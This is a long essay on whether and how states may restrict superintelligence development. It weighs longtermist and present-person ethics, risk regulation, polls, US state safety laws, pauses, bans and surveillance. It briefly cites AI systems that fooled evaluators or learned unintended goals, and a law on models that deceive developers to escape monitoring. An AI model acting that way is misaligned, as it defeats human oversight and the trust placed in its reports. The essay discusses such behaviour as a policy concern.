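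Someone who thinks the loss of the future is as bad as everyone's deaths has twice as much reason to spend money on preventing extinction as someone who counts only the deaths. That could tip a close decision, but it wouldn't justify spending $1 trillion on a one-in-a-million chance of success, whereas the full longtermist weight would justify it many times over. The weight given to the future has much less effect on the best length of delay. Moderate concern for humanity's survival adds four to six years, and even the full longtermist weight adds only 18, because a long enough delay exposes humanity to other dangers.

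The reasons that Scheffler, Frick and Ord give don't automatically belong in the middle of the table. Scheffler's probably does, since it depends on how much worse living people's own lives would be without successors. But someone could share Frick's belief that humanity is valuable in itself and also hold that its survival matters more than anything else. Someone could also feel so bound by Burke's partnership between generations that no sacrifice seems too great to continue it. Such people would face the same extreme demands as a strong longtermist, even though their reasoning doesn't involve adding up future lives.

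## Can a risk to people alive today justify coercion?

A calculation of life expectancy that favours a ten-year delay is unlikely to persuade AI companies to wait. A government that wanted them to wait would have to threaten fines, shut down data centres or send people to prison. Showing that the delay does more good than harm isn't enough to justify that coercion. A state could save thousands of lives a year by forcing healthy people to give up a kidney, but almost nobody thinks it should be allowed to. The most promising further reason for coercing AI companies is that they put other people at risk, which is also why police may stop a drunk driver.

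### Harm to others

The argument has three premises:

1. A state may stop someone from imposing a serious risk of death on other people without their consent, if milder measures would not reduce the risk enough.
2. Companies that develop superintelligence impose such a risk on nearly everyone alive.
3. Milder measures would not reduce it enough.

It follows that a state may stop them. No future person appears in any of the premises.

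The first premise is a version of the harm principle. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a member only to prevent harm to others, never just for the person's own good. He included risks of harm, writing that an action that brings "a definite risk of damage" to others is a matter for morality or law, not liberty. But Mill warned that harm doesn't always justify interference. For example, a successful business can ruin its rivals, and the law rightly offers them no remedy. A risk to others makes coercion a legitimate option, but a state still has to consider how large the risk is and what people would lose by being coerced.

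Almost everything people do puts someone at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of killing people would still violate a right not to be killed. Forbidding every risk would rule out driving, but allowing any risk as long as the risk-taker pays for the damage would be too permissive, because nobody can compensate the dead and everyone else would live in fear. Nozick let people prohibit dangerous activities, but thought they should compensate those whom the prohibition seriously disadvantages. For example, if others forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, they might owe him the cost of taxis, because he loses a normal part of life for their safety. They would owe nothing to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on a stranger.

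If a company caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive damages. Lawsuits and insurance, which deter most industrial carelessness, would therefore do little to deter carelessness of this kind, which supports the third premise. Under Nozick's principle, the company would have a weak claim to compensation for a ban on superintelligence, because building it is not a normal part of anyone's life. Sick people who were hoping it would lead to a cure would have a stronger claim.

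A developer might dispute the second premise by arguing that if it stopped, a rival would build the same system a few months later, so its own contribution to the danger is small. But if ten factories together poison a river, a state may restrict all ten, even if closing any one of them would leave the water deadly. The objection is more serious when the rivals are abroad, because a law that stops only some developers may harm them without making anyone much safer. If so, the law fails as a protective measure, whatever rights people have.

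### When the victims might also benefit

Superintelligence could greatly extend the lives of the people it endangers, whereas pedestrians gain nothing from drunk driving. This is why Bostrom prefers the comparison with risky heart surgery. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, even if the operation is worth the risk.

Doctors sometimes presume consent, for example when a patient arrives unconscious and will die without treatment. Nobody has to presume what eight billion people want from AI, because many of them can say, and their answers differ. A 50-year-old with a fatal nerve disease may want superintelligence tomorrow, while a healthy 25-year-old may refuse the risk. A surgeon can treat the first without endangering the second, but a superintelligence that kills the first will kill the second too. Mill thought people should be free to take risks themselves, and to involve others who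 give "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Volunteers would be entitled to take this gamble if it endangered only them.

People can't each have an absolute veto over the risks others impose on them, or one resident could block every power station. A ban on superintelligence also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If superintelligence would cure someone with a nerve disease, a state that forbids it seems to be acting like a person who holds back a lifeguard. We usually judge stopping a rescue much more harshly than failing to rescue someone oneself.

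But nobody is entitled to be rescued regardless of the danger to others. Suppose an ambulance can reach five dying patients in time only by driving through a crowd, with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in it. A police officer who blocks the road does not wrong the patients, though he would if the chance were one in a billion. Whether a ban on superintelligence wrongs those who die waiting therefore depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how likely it is to save them. Even a justified ban leaves them worse off in order to protect other people. On Nozick's principle, the people it protects owe them something in return, such as generous funding for ordinary medical research and a promise to end the delay once it is no longer needed.

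The ambulance case leaves out one complication. In the case of superintelligence, everyone in the crowd is also a patient or will become one.

### Could we justify the risk to each person?

Contractualists disagree about when someone could reasonably reject a principle if nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists compare the losses people end up with.

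Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. On the ex post view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so the government must choose the first vaccine. Frick thinks the government may choose the second, because every parent who thought only of their own child would choose it. If doctors knew in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to save, those children would gain nothing from it, and the government would have to choose the first.

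The ex ante view needs some limit. A lottery that picked a few people for fatal medical experiments could improve everyone's prospects if the experiments led to enough cures. Frick argues that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, and nobody could justify the final stage to a person the lottery picked. This requirement doesn't rule out launching superintelligence, because a launch never singles out a victim.

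If everyone had the same prospects, ex ante contractualism would support whatever launch date gave each person the longest expected life. But the old and the young have different interests. Suppose again that a launch now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, so that it is 7% in ten years. With the same death rates by age as in the earlier timing example, a ten-year wait changes expected life as follows:

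| If the launch succeeds | Healthy 20-year-old | 75-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives another 1,400 years | gains 185 years | loses 440 years |
| Everyone lives 20 years longer than otherwise | gains 11 years | loses 4 years |

Frick's method compares the strongest individual claims and doesn't add up weaker ones. If superintelligence extends lives to 1,400 years, the strongest claim is the 75-year-old's claim against waiting. If it adds only 20 years, the strongest is the 20-year-old's claim against launching. These numbers are calculated as if dying in a failed launch and dying during the wait were equally bad. A contractualist could reply that killing someone wrongs them more than preventing their rescue does. To reverse the result in the first row, a year lost to a launch would have to count about 2.4 times as much as a year lost to waiting.

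The ex post view normally forbids more risks than the ex ante view, but it may be more lenient here. Each child in the vaccine case faces a separate risk, so some are almost certain to die. A launch kills everyone or nobody, so there is an 80% chance that it leaves no victims. A ten-year delay is certain to leave victims if the medicine would have worked. A victim of the launch and a victim of the delay would both lose their lives, but the victim of the delay is much more likely to exist.

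Counting victims changes this. Launching now instead of in ten years would kill an extra 13% of people on average, or about a billion. About 640 million people would die of ordinary causes during the wait, and an immediate launch would save 80% of them, or about half a billion. Many contractualists favor the larger group when complaints are equally serious, so they could accept the delay.

Contractualism therefore supports coercion most clearly if the medical benefits of superintelligence would be modest. If those benefits would be enormous, the case for a ban depends on counting victims or giving extra weight to the wrong of killing.

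### What regulators already forbid

Officials have long had to decide how much danger an industry may impose on its neighbours. In Britain, much of this work falls to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sets guidelines for the yearly risk of death to a member of the public:

| Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
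| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

A 1% risk of death over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the limit HSE suggests for the public and equal to its limit for workers in dangerous jobs, though those workers chose their jobs and are paid for them. HSE bases such limits on the idea that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection", and compares costs with benefits mainly for risks below the limit. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still bases its decisions on the same idea of tolerable risk.

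Exceeding the limit does not automatically justify a permanent ban. An operator may continue if it can modify the activity enough to bring the risk within the limit. If compulsory testing, better security or a licence could cut AI risk from 1% to 0.1% per decade, a ban would be disproportionate. If those measures could cut it only to 0.5%, a state could suspend development until companies found something better.

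Under HSE's separate guideline for disasters, an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. A 2% chance of an AI takeover in ten years is 1 in 500 a year, and in the earlier example a takeover kills four billion people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, extends the guideline to larger death tolls by reducing the tolerable frequency in proportion. For four billion deaths, the limit is 1 in 400 billion a year. Nobody could show that any powerful technology meets that standard, and HSE intended the original guideline only for major industrial sites.

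The ordinary limit also gives strange results if a state applies it rigidly to superintelligence. Even if we spread the danger of a launch over ten years, the limit allows a total risk of only 0.1%. A risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year takes 50 years to get that low. Most people now over 40 would be dead by then. The wait is also longer than the 29 years that best served humanity's long-run survival in the timing model, so respecting the rights of living people can require more caution than longtermism does.

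HSE leaves room for a different answer, because it calls its limits guidelines to interpret with common sense and allows exceptions. It also notes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more, for instance by powering life-support machines. A technology that could greatly reduce deaths from disease would have a better claim to an exception than any chemical plant. But HSE says risks can be tolerated for their benefits only if they have been properly assessed and controlled as far as is practicable. The developers of superintelligence would have to meet that condition before appealing to its benefits.

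### How uncertain can the danger be?

The 1% risk comes from multiplying several guesses. The alternative guesses given earlier put a person's risk over ten years between 1 in 8,000 and 13.5%, or between an eighth of HSE's limit and 135 times it. Even the lowest figure is about 12 times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable, so a regulator who believed it would still require any practicable precautions, though not a ban.

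Forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on both sides of the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the limit. The median expert gave 3%, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is almost four times the limit.

A regulator can act without settling this disagreement. Suppose the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that fears of AI takeover are completely mistaken, and a 20% chance that the 1% estimate is right. The expected risk is then 0.2% over ten years, which is still twice the limit. It falls to the limit only if the regulator is 90% sure that the fears are baseless. A state may therefore have grounds to restrict AI even if most of its advisers think the danger is imaginary, provided it has good reason to take the others seriously.

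Without that proviso, anyone could demand a ban by imagining a large enough disaster. Mill required a "definite" risk, and HSE itself warns that regulators who focus on individual rights may rely on unrealistic worst cases and overestimate dangers. A fair standard would require evidence that people outside the worried group can examine. Some evidence of this kind exists. Shulman and Thornley cite a robot hand that used a camera trick to convince people it had completed its task, and a video-game player that seemed to have learned to collect a coin but kept heading for the right-hand side of the level after researchers moved the coin. These cases show that training can produce goals nobody intended, but not that a more capable system would seize power, so the 1% estimate still rests largely on judgment.

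In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the philosopher Bastian Steuwer distinguishes epistemic risk, which depends on what we know, from objective risk, which depends on how the world is. He argues that a low probability of harm should weaken a person's complaint only when the risk is objective. A finished AI system may already be certain to turn on its makers or certain not to. In that case, a 10% estimate reflects only our ignorance. If the system is deadly, then on Steuwer's view each person's complaint has nearly its full strength rather than a tenth of it. Officials still have to decide without knowing which kind of system they face, but they can't dismiss the complaint as small just because the danger is uncertain.

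Some of the people creating the risk believe it is real. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said many of his colleagues think they are building something that "could kill everyone on the planet", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Developers who believe this can't defend themselves by saying that others disagree, just as a driver who thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian can't defend himself by saying that other drivers think the road is clear. This argument doesn't apply to developers who sincerely think the danger is negligible, but a company can less easily call the fear baseless when its own safety staff share it.

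### What majorities want

In 2025, public figures as different as Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

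American polls suggest this support doesn't exist yet. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". The institute campaigns for such restrictions, but polls by others also find widespread concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

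Support for an outright ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about making it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proves such systems safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% chose this ban over no regulation, while 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them" (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). That condition could amount to a long ban if nobody can meet it.

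In two polls from September 2026, most people supported a pause in AI development when asked only whether they backed it, but fewer chose one when they could choose a slowdown instead. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator sets rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

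Some of these questions included a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and in a Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But slower development sounds much less bad than dying before a cure arrives. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. If people were thinking mainly about living longer, we would expect older people to be keener on speed. They may doubt that AI will bring such medicine, care more about other things, or never have considered the question.

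A majority vote doesn't by itself justify a restriction. A majority could vote to ban a harmless religion, and Mill wrote *On Liberty* partly to warn against such abuses of power. A majority also can't consent to a deadly risk on behalf of people who refuse it. But when a risk is serious and reasonable people disagree about how much to tolerate, someone has to set the limit, and voters have a better claim to set it than the companies that profit from the activity. British officials accepted something like this after an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 inquiry report, as quoted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommended that HSE publish its guidelines on tolerable risk because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

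Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk. They can restrain American companies, but they can't consent to the risk or give up a possible cure on behalf of a nurse in Lagos, who has no vote on either decision. This is a reason to seek international agreement, but not to let the companies decide for her in the meantime.

### What would merely possible people add?

Longtermists could greatly strengthen the case for coercion by also counting the future lives that extinction would prevent. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and a state might seem justified in stopping almost anything that increased the risk.

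But merely possible people don't fit into the argument from harm to others. Someone who never exists suffers no harm and has no complaint. Nobody can ask them to consent to the gamble or compensate them for it. Beard and Kaczmarek deny that contractualists must ignore such people. Even if they are right, it is hard to see how a state could justify its use of force to someone whose existence depends on whether the state uses force.

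The longtermist would need a different first premise, for example that a state may coerce people to bring more good lives into existence. That premise seems to allow a state to force people to have children, which almost everyone rejects. A longtermist can answer that forced childbearing violates people's bodies while a ban on training AI systems does not. This is true, but a longtermist who relies on it concedes that the number of future lives doesn't settle what a state may do to people now. Greaves and MacAskill similarly limit their claim about duty to acts that violate no serious moral constraint.

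Most citizens care only a limited amount about whether future generations exist, so Shulman and Thornley also call a policy as extreme as the longtermist argument requires "democratically unacceptable".

This objection could mean that voters would remove a government that tried it, which is a prediction and might stop being true. It could also mean that a government has no right to impose such burdens on citizens who reject the reason for them, which would hold even if the government could stay in power. Shulman and Thornley's practical advice fits both readings. They want longtermists to commit to supporting policies based on cost-benefit analysis in politics, and to seek more for the future only by persuading people to want it. They expect this to lower existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would.

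A longtermist might answer that democracy has often failed people without votes. Children and foreigners can't vote, but a government has no right to sacrifice them whenever the majority doesn't care. Future generations may need protection for the same reason. The comparison works well for people who will exist whatever the government does, such as a child due next month, but less well for people who will exist only if the government adopts the policy. If it doesn't, they will never exist and so will have no complaint.

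A better answer is that a state may stop developers because they endanger living people who haven't consented, and that future people give it an additional reason to do so. The state can then consider everything at stake when it decides whether to stop them and for how long. Similarly, judges may consider deterrence when they decide how severely to punish a guilty person, although deterrence could never justify punishing an innocent one.

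In the timing model, a wait of about 11 years was best for the average person alive today, while 29 years was best for humanity's long-run survival. The extra 18 years would, on average, shorten the lives of people alive today. They might still be justified without appealing to future people, because a launch after 11 years would have a 6% chance of killing everyone, and anyone who refused that gamble could object on their own behalf. But many old and sick people would want to take it. A longtermist who asked them to wait would have to show that other living people's right to refuse outweighed their hope of a cure, or persuade them to give up that hope for people who may never exist.

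## Which AI policies still stand without future people?

In the timing models, humanity can simply choose to delay. In practice, somebody has to pass a law or sign a treaty and then enforce it. Enforcement costs money, gives officials power that they may misuse, and sometimes fails. People alive today bear all of these burdens, along with the deaths that occur during a delay.

A policy stands without future people if people alive today gain from it on almost any reasonable estimate of the danger. It doesn't stand if only the benefits to later generations could make it worthwhile. Other policies fall between these, and people alive today should support them if they think AI is very dangerous and oppose them if they think it is fairly safe.

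Delay is usually the largest drawback of a policy to reduce AI risk. When the risk is 20%, a policy has to lower it by about 0.5 percentage points for each year of delay to be worthwhile, or about 0.01 points for each week.

### Research and reporting

Publicly funded safety research is the mildest policy, because it forbids nothing, and it still stands without future people, at least in a country as large and rich as the United States. A $10 billion programme costs each American about $30 over ten years and only has to lower the risk by 0.002 percentage points to be worth it. Britain has about a fifth as many people and officially values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same programme would have to lower the risk by 25 times as much to be worth its cost to Britain alone. That is still only about 5% of the risk on Ord's estimate, and Britain could share the cost with other countries.

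Three American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report on their own safety. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026; the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

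The main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days to report, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York also requires them to summarize, normally every three months, the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because an AI takeover could begin before a model is released.

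Voters can support these rules without caring about future generations. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report within three days if, outside a test, a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

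Suppose that complying with the three laws costs the industry $100 million a year. Over ten years that is a tenth of the cost of the research programme, so the laws would have to lower the risk by only 0.0002 percentage points, or about 1 in 500,000, to justify their cost. The laws needn't delay anything, because a company can publish its report on the day it releases a model. If they delayed superintelligence by a week, they would have to lower the risk by about 50 times as much.

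The laws may not achieve much. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), they focus on transparency and reporting and place few limits on what companies may build. Each company writes its own safety plan. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, but the auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its plan, not whether its AI is safe. No state body has an explicit right to see the full audit report. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties.

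Even so, disclosure, incident reports and audits are all still justified without counting future people, since early warning of one serious incident could be worth many times their cost. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred companies from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. Such rules cost almost nothing and make the reports more believable.

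### Licences

A licence requirement bars a company from training or releasing an AI system until a regulator approves it. None of the three state laws goes that far. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to DLA Piper, it would have the government license the organisations that audit AI companies, which is much milder than licensing the AI systems.

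Regulators would first have to decide which systems need a licence. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more ordinary systems, and it could miss a dangerous one trained more efficiently. A threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to design a biological weapon or evade monitoring, would target dangerous systems more accurately but would need reliable tests. Bostrom thinks that allowing AI once it meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

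How much a licence harms people alive today depends mainly on how safe a system has to be to get one. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% now and research lowers it by 10% a year. If companies may launch once the risk is 6%, they wait 11 years. About 8% of people die of ordinary causes during the wait, and the launch kills 6% of the rest on average, for a total of 14%. That is clearly better than the 20% an immediate launch would kill on average.

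If the regulator insists on a risk of 1%, the wait is 28 years. At the current death rate, about 19% of people alive today would die during the wait, and the actual share would be higher because they are getting older. Adding the remaining risk from the launch brings the total to at least 20%, so for them this licence is no better than having none.

The same strict rule makes much more sense to someone who thinks an immediate launch has a 95% chance of killing everyone. Reducing the risk to 1% would then take 43 years, and perhaps half of the people alive today would die before the launch, but that is much better than a 95% chance that everyone dies. The case for licences therefore depends on how dangerous a launch would be and on whether the regulator chooses a level of risk that suits the people it is protecting.

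### A short pause before release

Pausing just before release causes less delay than slowing down for years, and it may be more useful, because researchers can study the system they are worried about. In the version of Bostrom's model where safety work speeds up sharply once such a system exists, a pause of three and a half months cuts a 5% risk to 3.5%. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points is well above the roughly 0.2 points needed to make the pause worthwhile.

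This advantage depends on the burst of progress. If research lowered the risk by only 10% a year, the same pause would remove 0.15 percentage points and narrowly fail. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can therefore support a few months of intensive testing, but has little reason to support a pause when there is little to test.

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a pause could come about. In the first, the leading developer stops voluntarily and uses up some of its lead over competitors. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator or police powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But that also limits how long the pause can last. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

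Suppose a leading developer stops training its most capable models for 11 days to repair a security fault. About 1.9 million people worldwide will die in that time. If the pause delays superintelligence by 11 days, it has to lower a 20% risk by about 0.016 percentage points, or 1 in 6,000, to be worthwhile.

The real delay would probably be shorter, because competitors would keep working. A developer with a particular fault to repair also has good reason to expect some benefit from a delay. Deciding to stop for six months would be much harder if a competitor were preparing to overtake the developer.

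### How a moratorium can fail

In Bostrom's second kind of pause, a government imposes a moratorium. In his third, several governments agree on a prohibition. Either could last much longer than a voluntary pause and do more damage if it went wrong.

A government might pause AI development too early. If people conclude that the pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Rules might produce what Bostrom calls "safety theater", with companies filling in forms while the dangerous work continues. Development might move abroad, underground, or into a military programme exempt from the pause. Secrecy would then make outside scrutiny harder, and a government with exclusive access to powerful AI might use it against its own citizens.

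Pausing the training of new models also doesn't stop progress in chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers might use that progress to make a sudden leap, and nobody would have had a chance to adapt to intermediate systems. Bostrom worries that a pause might even last until people can build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, when no government could control it.

A related bill in Congress would reduce one of these dangers but create other problems. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The bill went to a committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). Limiting data centres would slow the build-up of computing power and the training of new models. But it would hold back ordinary AI services, while companies with large existing data centres could continue their most dangerous work.

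We can estimate how likely a moratorium can be to backfire before it leaves people alive today worse off. Suppose a government orders a five-year moratorium when the risk is 20%. If it works, research lowers the risk to 12%. If it backfires, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead, the risk rises to 30%. On the usual assumptions about ordinary deaths, people alive today gain only if the chance of backfiring is below about 30%. If the aim is humanity's long-run survival, the limit is about 43%, because ordinary deaths during the moratorium don't count against it.

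An international agreement could avoid some failures because developers would have fewer places to move to, but it could also be harder to end. Bostrom fears that a temporary moratorium might become permanent, or that governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. If one country suspected another of cheating, the agreement could lead to war. Bostrom thinks a limited deal would avoid some of these problems. For instance, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

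### Bans without an end date

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on September 23, 2026. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill is not law and has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

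The proposal combines a licence, a temporary pause and a permanent ban, and people alive today could reasonably support some of these and not others. The pause has no fixed length, so how much they would lose from it depends on how quickly the new department starts work. If that takes two years and development actually stops, the pause would have to lower a 20% risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile for them.

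The permanent ban is harder to justify, partly because it is so broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would apply to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that has the abilities needed to disempower humanity. A system that only matches people falls well short of superintelligence in the usual sense, but it might already speed up medical research. A ban this broad would prevent more of the danger than a ban on superintelligence alone, but it would also give up more of the benefit.

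In the go/no-go model, a permanent ban is better for people alive today only when the risk of extinction is above 97%. That threshold drops to 33% if success would add only 20 years of life, and it can fall below 10% for someone who doubts the medical benefits and discounts the future. So people who agree about the risk can disagree about a permanent ban because they expect different medical benefits.

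A ban that lasts forever is unjustified even if we count future people. In Binder's model, a war or pandemic eventually destroys humanity if it never builds superintelligence, so a longtermist should want a very long delay but not a permanent one. A later Congress could repeal the act, so the ban may turn out to be temporary. In that case, both longtermists and people alive today have less to fear from it.

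Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no time limit, though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. It would also forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the American state laws begin to require reports.

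Yudkowsky and Soares can defend such a treaty without mentioning future people. If the risk of extinction is 95%, the average person loses about half a year of expected life from a year's delay, because some people die who might have lived through a successful launch. But they also gain about one more year before a launch that would probably kill them, so waiting is better even if safety research achieves nothing. This holds at any risk above about 90%, until the people waiting grow older and their death rate rises.

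At a 5% risk, the same year of delay shortens the average person's expected life by nine years. A ten-year ban could not make up for that loss even if it removed the entire risk. No amount of laboratory success would change this result, but smaller medical benefits would.

Some people support a ban without being almost certain of disaster. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, said publicly that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. That implies a probability above 50%. At 50%, if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, people alive today would do best to wait about 20 years. A wait of that length is consistent with Scholz's description of a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

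Enforcing a treaty could also start a war. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Suppose that enforcement brings a 2% chance of a war that kills half of humanity. This adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of death. That is a small increase for someone who would otherwise expect a 95% chance of dying, but for someone at 5%, the treaty would have to remove a fifth of that risk just to offset the risk from war.

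### Watching everyone

A treaty that tracks chips works only while training dangerous AI takes many chips. If anyone could train such a system at home, inspectors would have to watch people instead of data centres.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers this kind of problem. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anyone could have made them with ordinary materials. A civilisation might survive such a discovery only if governments could cooperate with one another and reliably stop individuals from using the technology. As an extreme illustration, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while computers searched the recordings for dangerous activity and alerted human officers. He warned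 that this system could enable tyranny and did not recommend that governments build it now.

A surveillance system is certain to do some harm. If constant monitoring makes every remaining year of a person's life 1% worse, that is as bad for them as a 1% risk of immediate death. Rulers might also use the system to stay in power. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and living under the tyranny is a quarter as bad as death. That is equivalent to another 2.5% risk of death, so surveillance must lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 3.5 percentage points for people alive today to benefit.

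These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that whether surveillance is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 95%, surveillance that reliably removed even a tenth of it would be worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, surveillance would have to remove 70% of the risk, and a milder measure might achieve much of the same reduction. In that case, people alive today should refuse surveillance and keep looking for alternatives.

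A longtermist could have even more reason to refuse surveillance. Rulers with complete surveillance and no foreign enemies might keep power for thousands of years. If that ruined most of humanity's future, a 10% chance of tyranny would be nearly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. To be worth it, surveillance would then have to lower extinction risk by almost ten percentage points instead of 3.5. Longtermists should therefore not always prefer the harshest policy.

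### Refuges

A refuge is a bunker or remote settlement where a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley call refuges a pure longtermist good, one that does little for people alive today but improves humanity's long-term prospects.

Suppose the US government spends $1.65 billion a year for ten years on refuges for 10,000 people. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe in that time, and that everyone in the refuges would survive it but would have died outside. The refuges would then save an expected 200 people at about $82 million each. That is about seven times the $11.8 million that the Department of Transportation is willing to pay to prevent a death, so refuges fail a cost-benefit test that leaves out future people.

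Refuges are an excellent buy for a longtermist. If the survivors have only a 1% chance of restoring a future that humanity would otherwise lose, the refuges lower the chance of losing it by 0.02 percentage points. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, that saves 20 billion lives in expectation, at less than a dollar each. Counting future people changes the case for refuges more than the case for any other policy considered here.

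Refuges are also less useful against AI than against nuclear winter or a pandemic, because a hostile superintelligence might search for hidden bunkers. Americans alive today can still choose to pay for refuges, at $5 a year each, because they want humanity to continue. The government would then be spending the money to follow its citizens' wishes rather than to protect their lives.

### The verdicts

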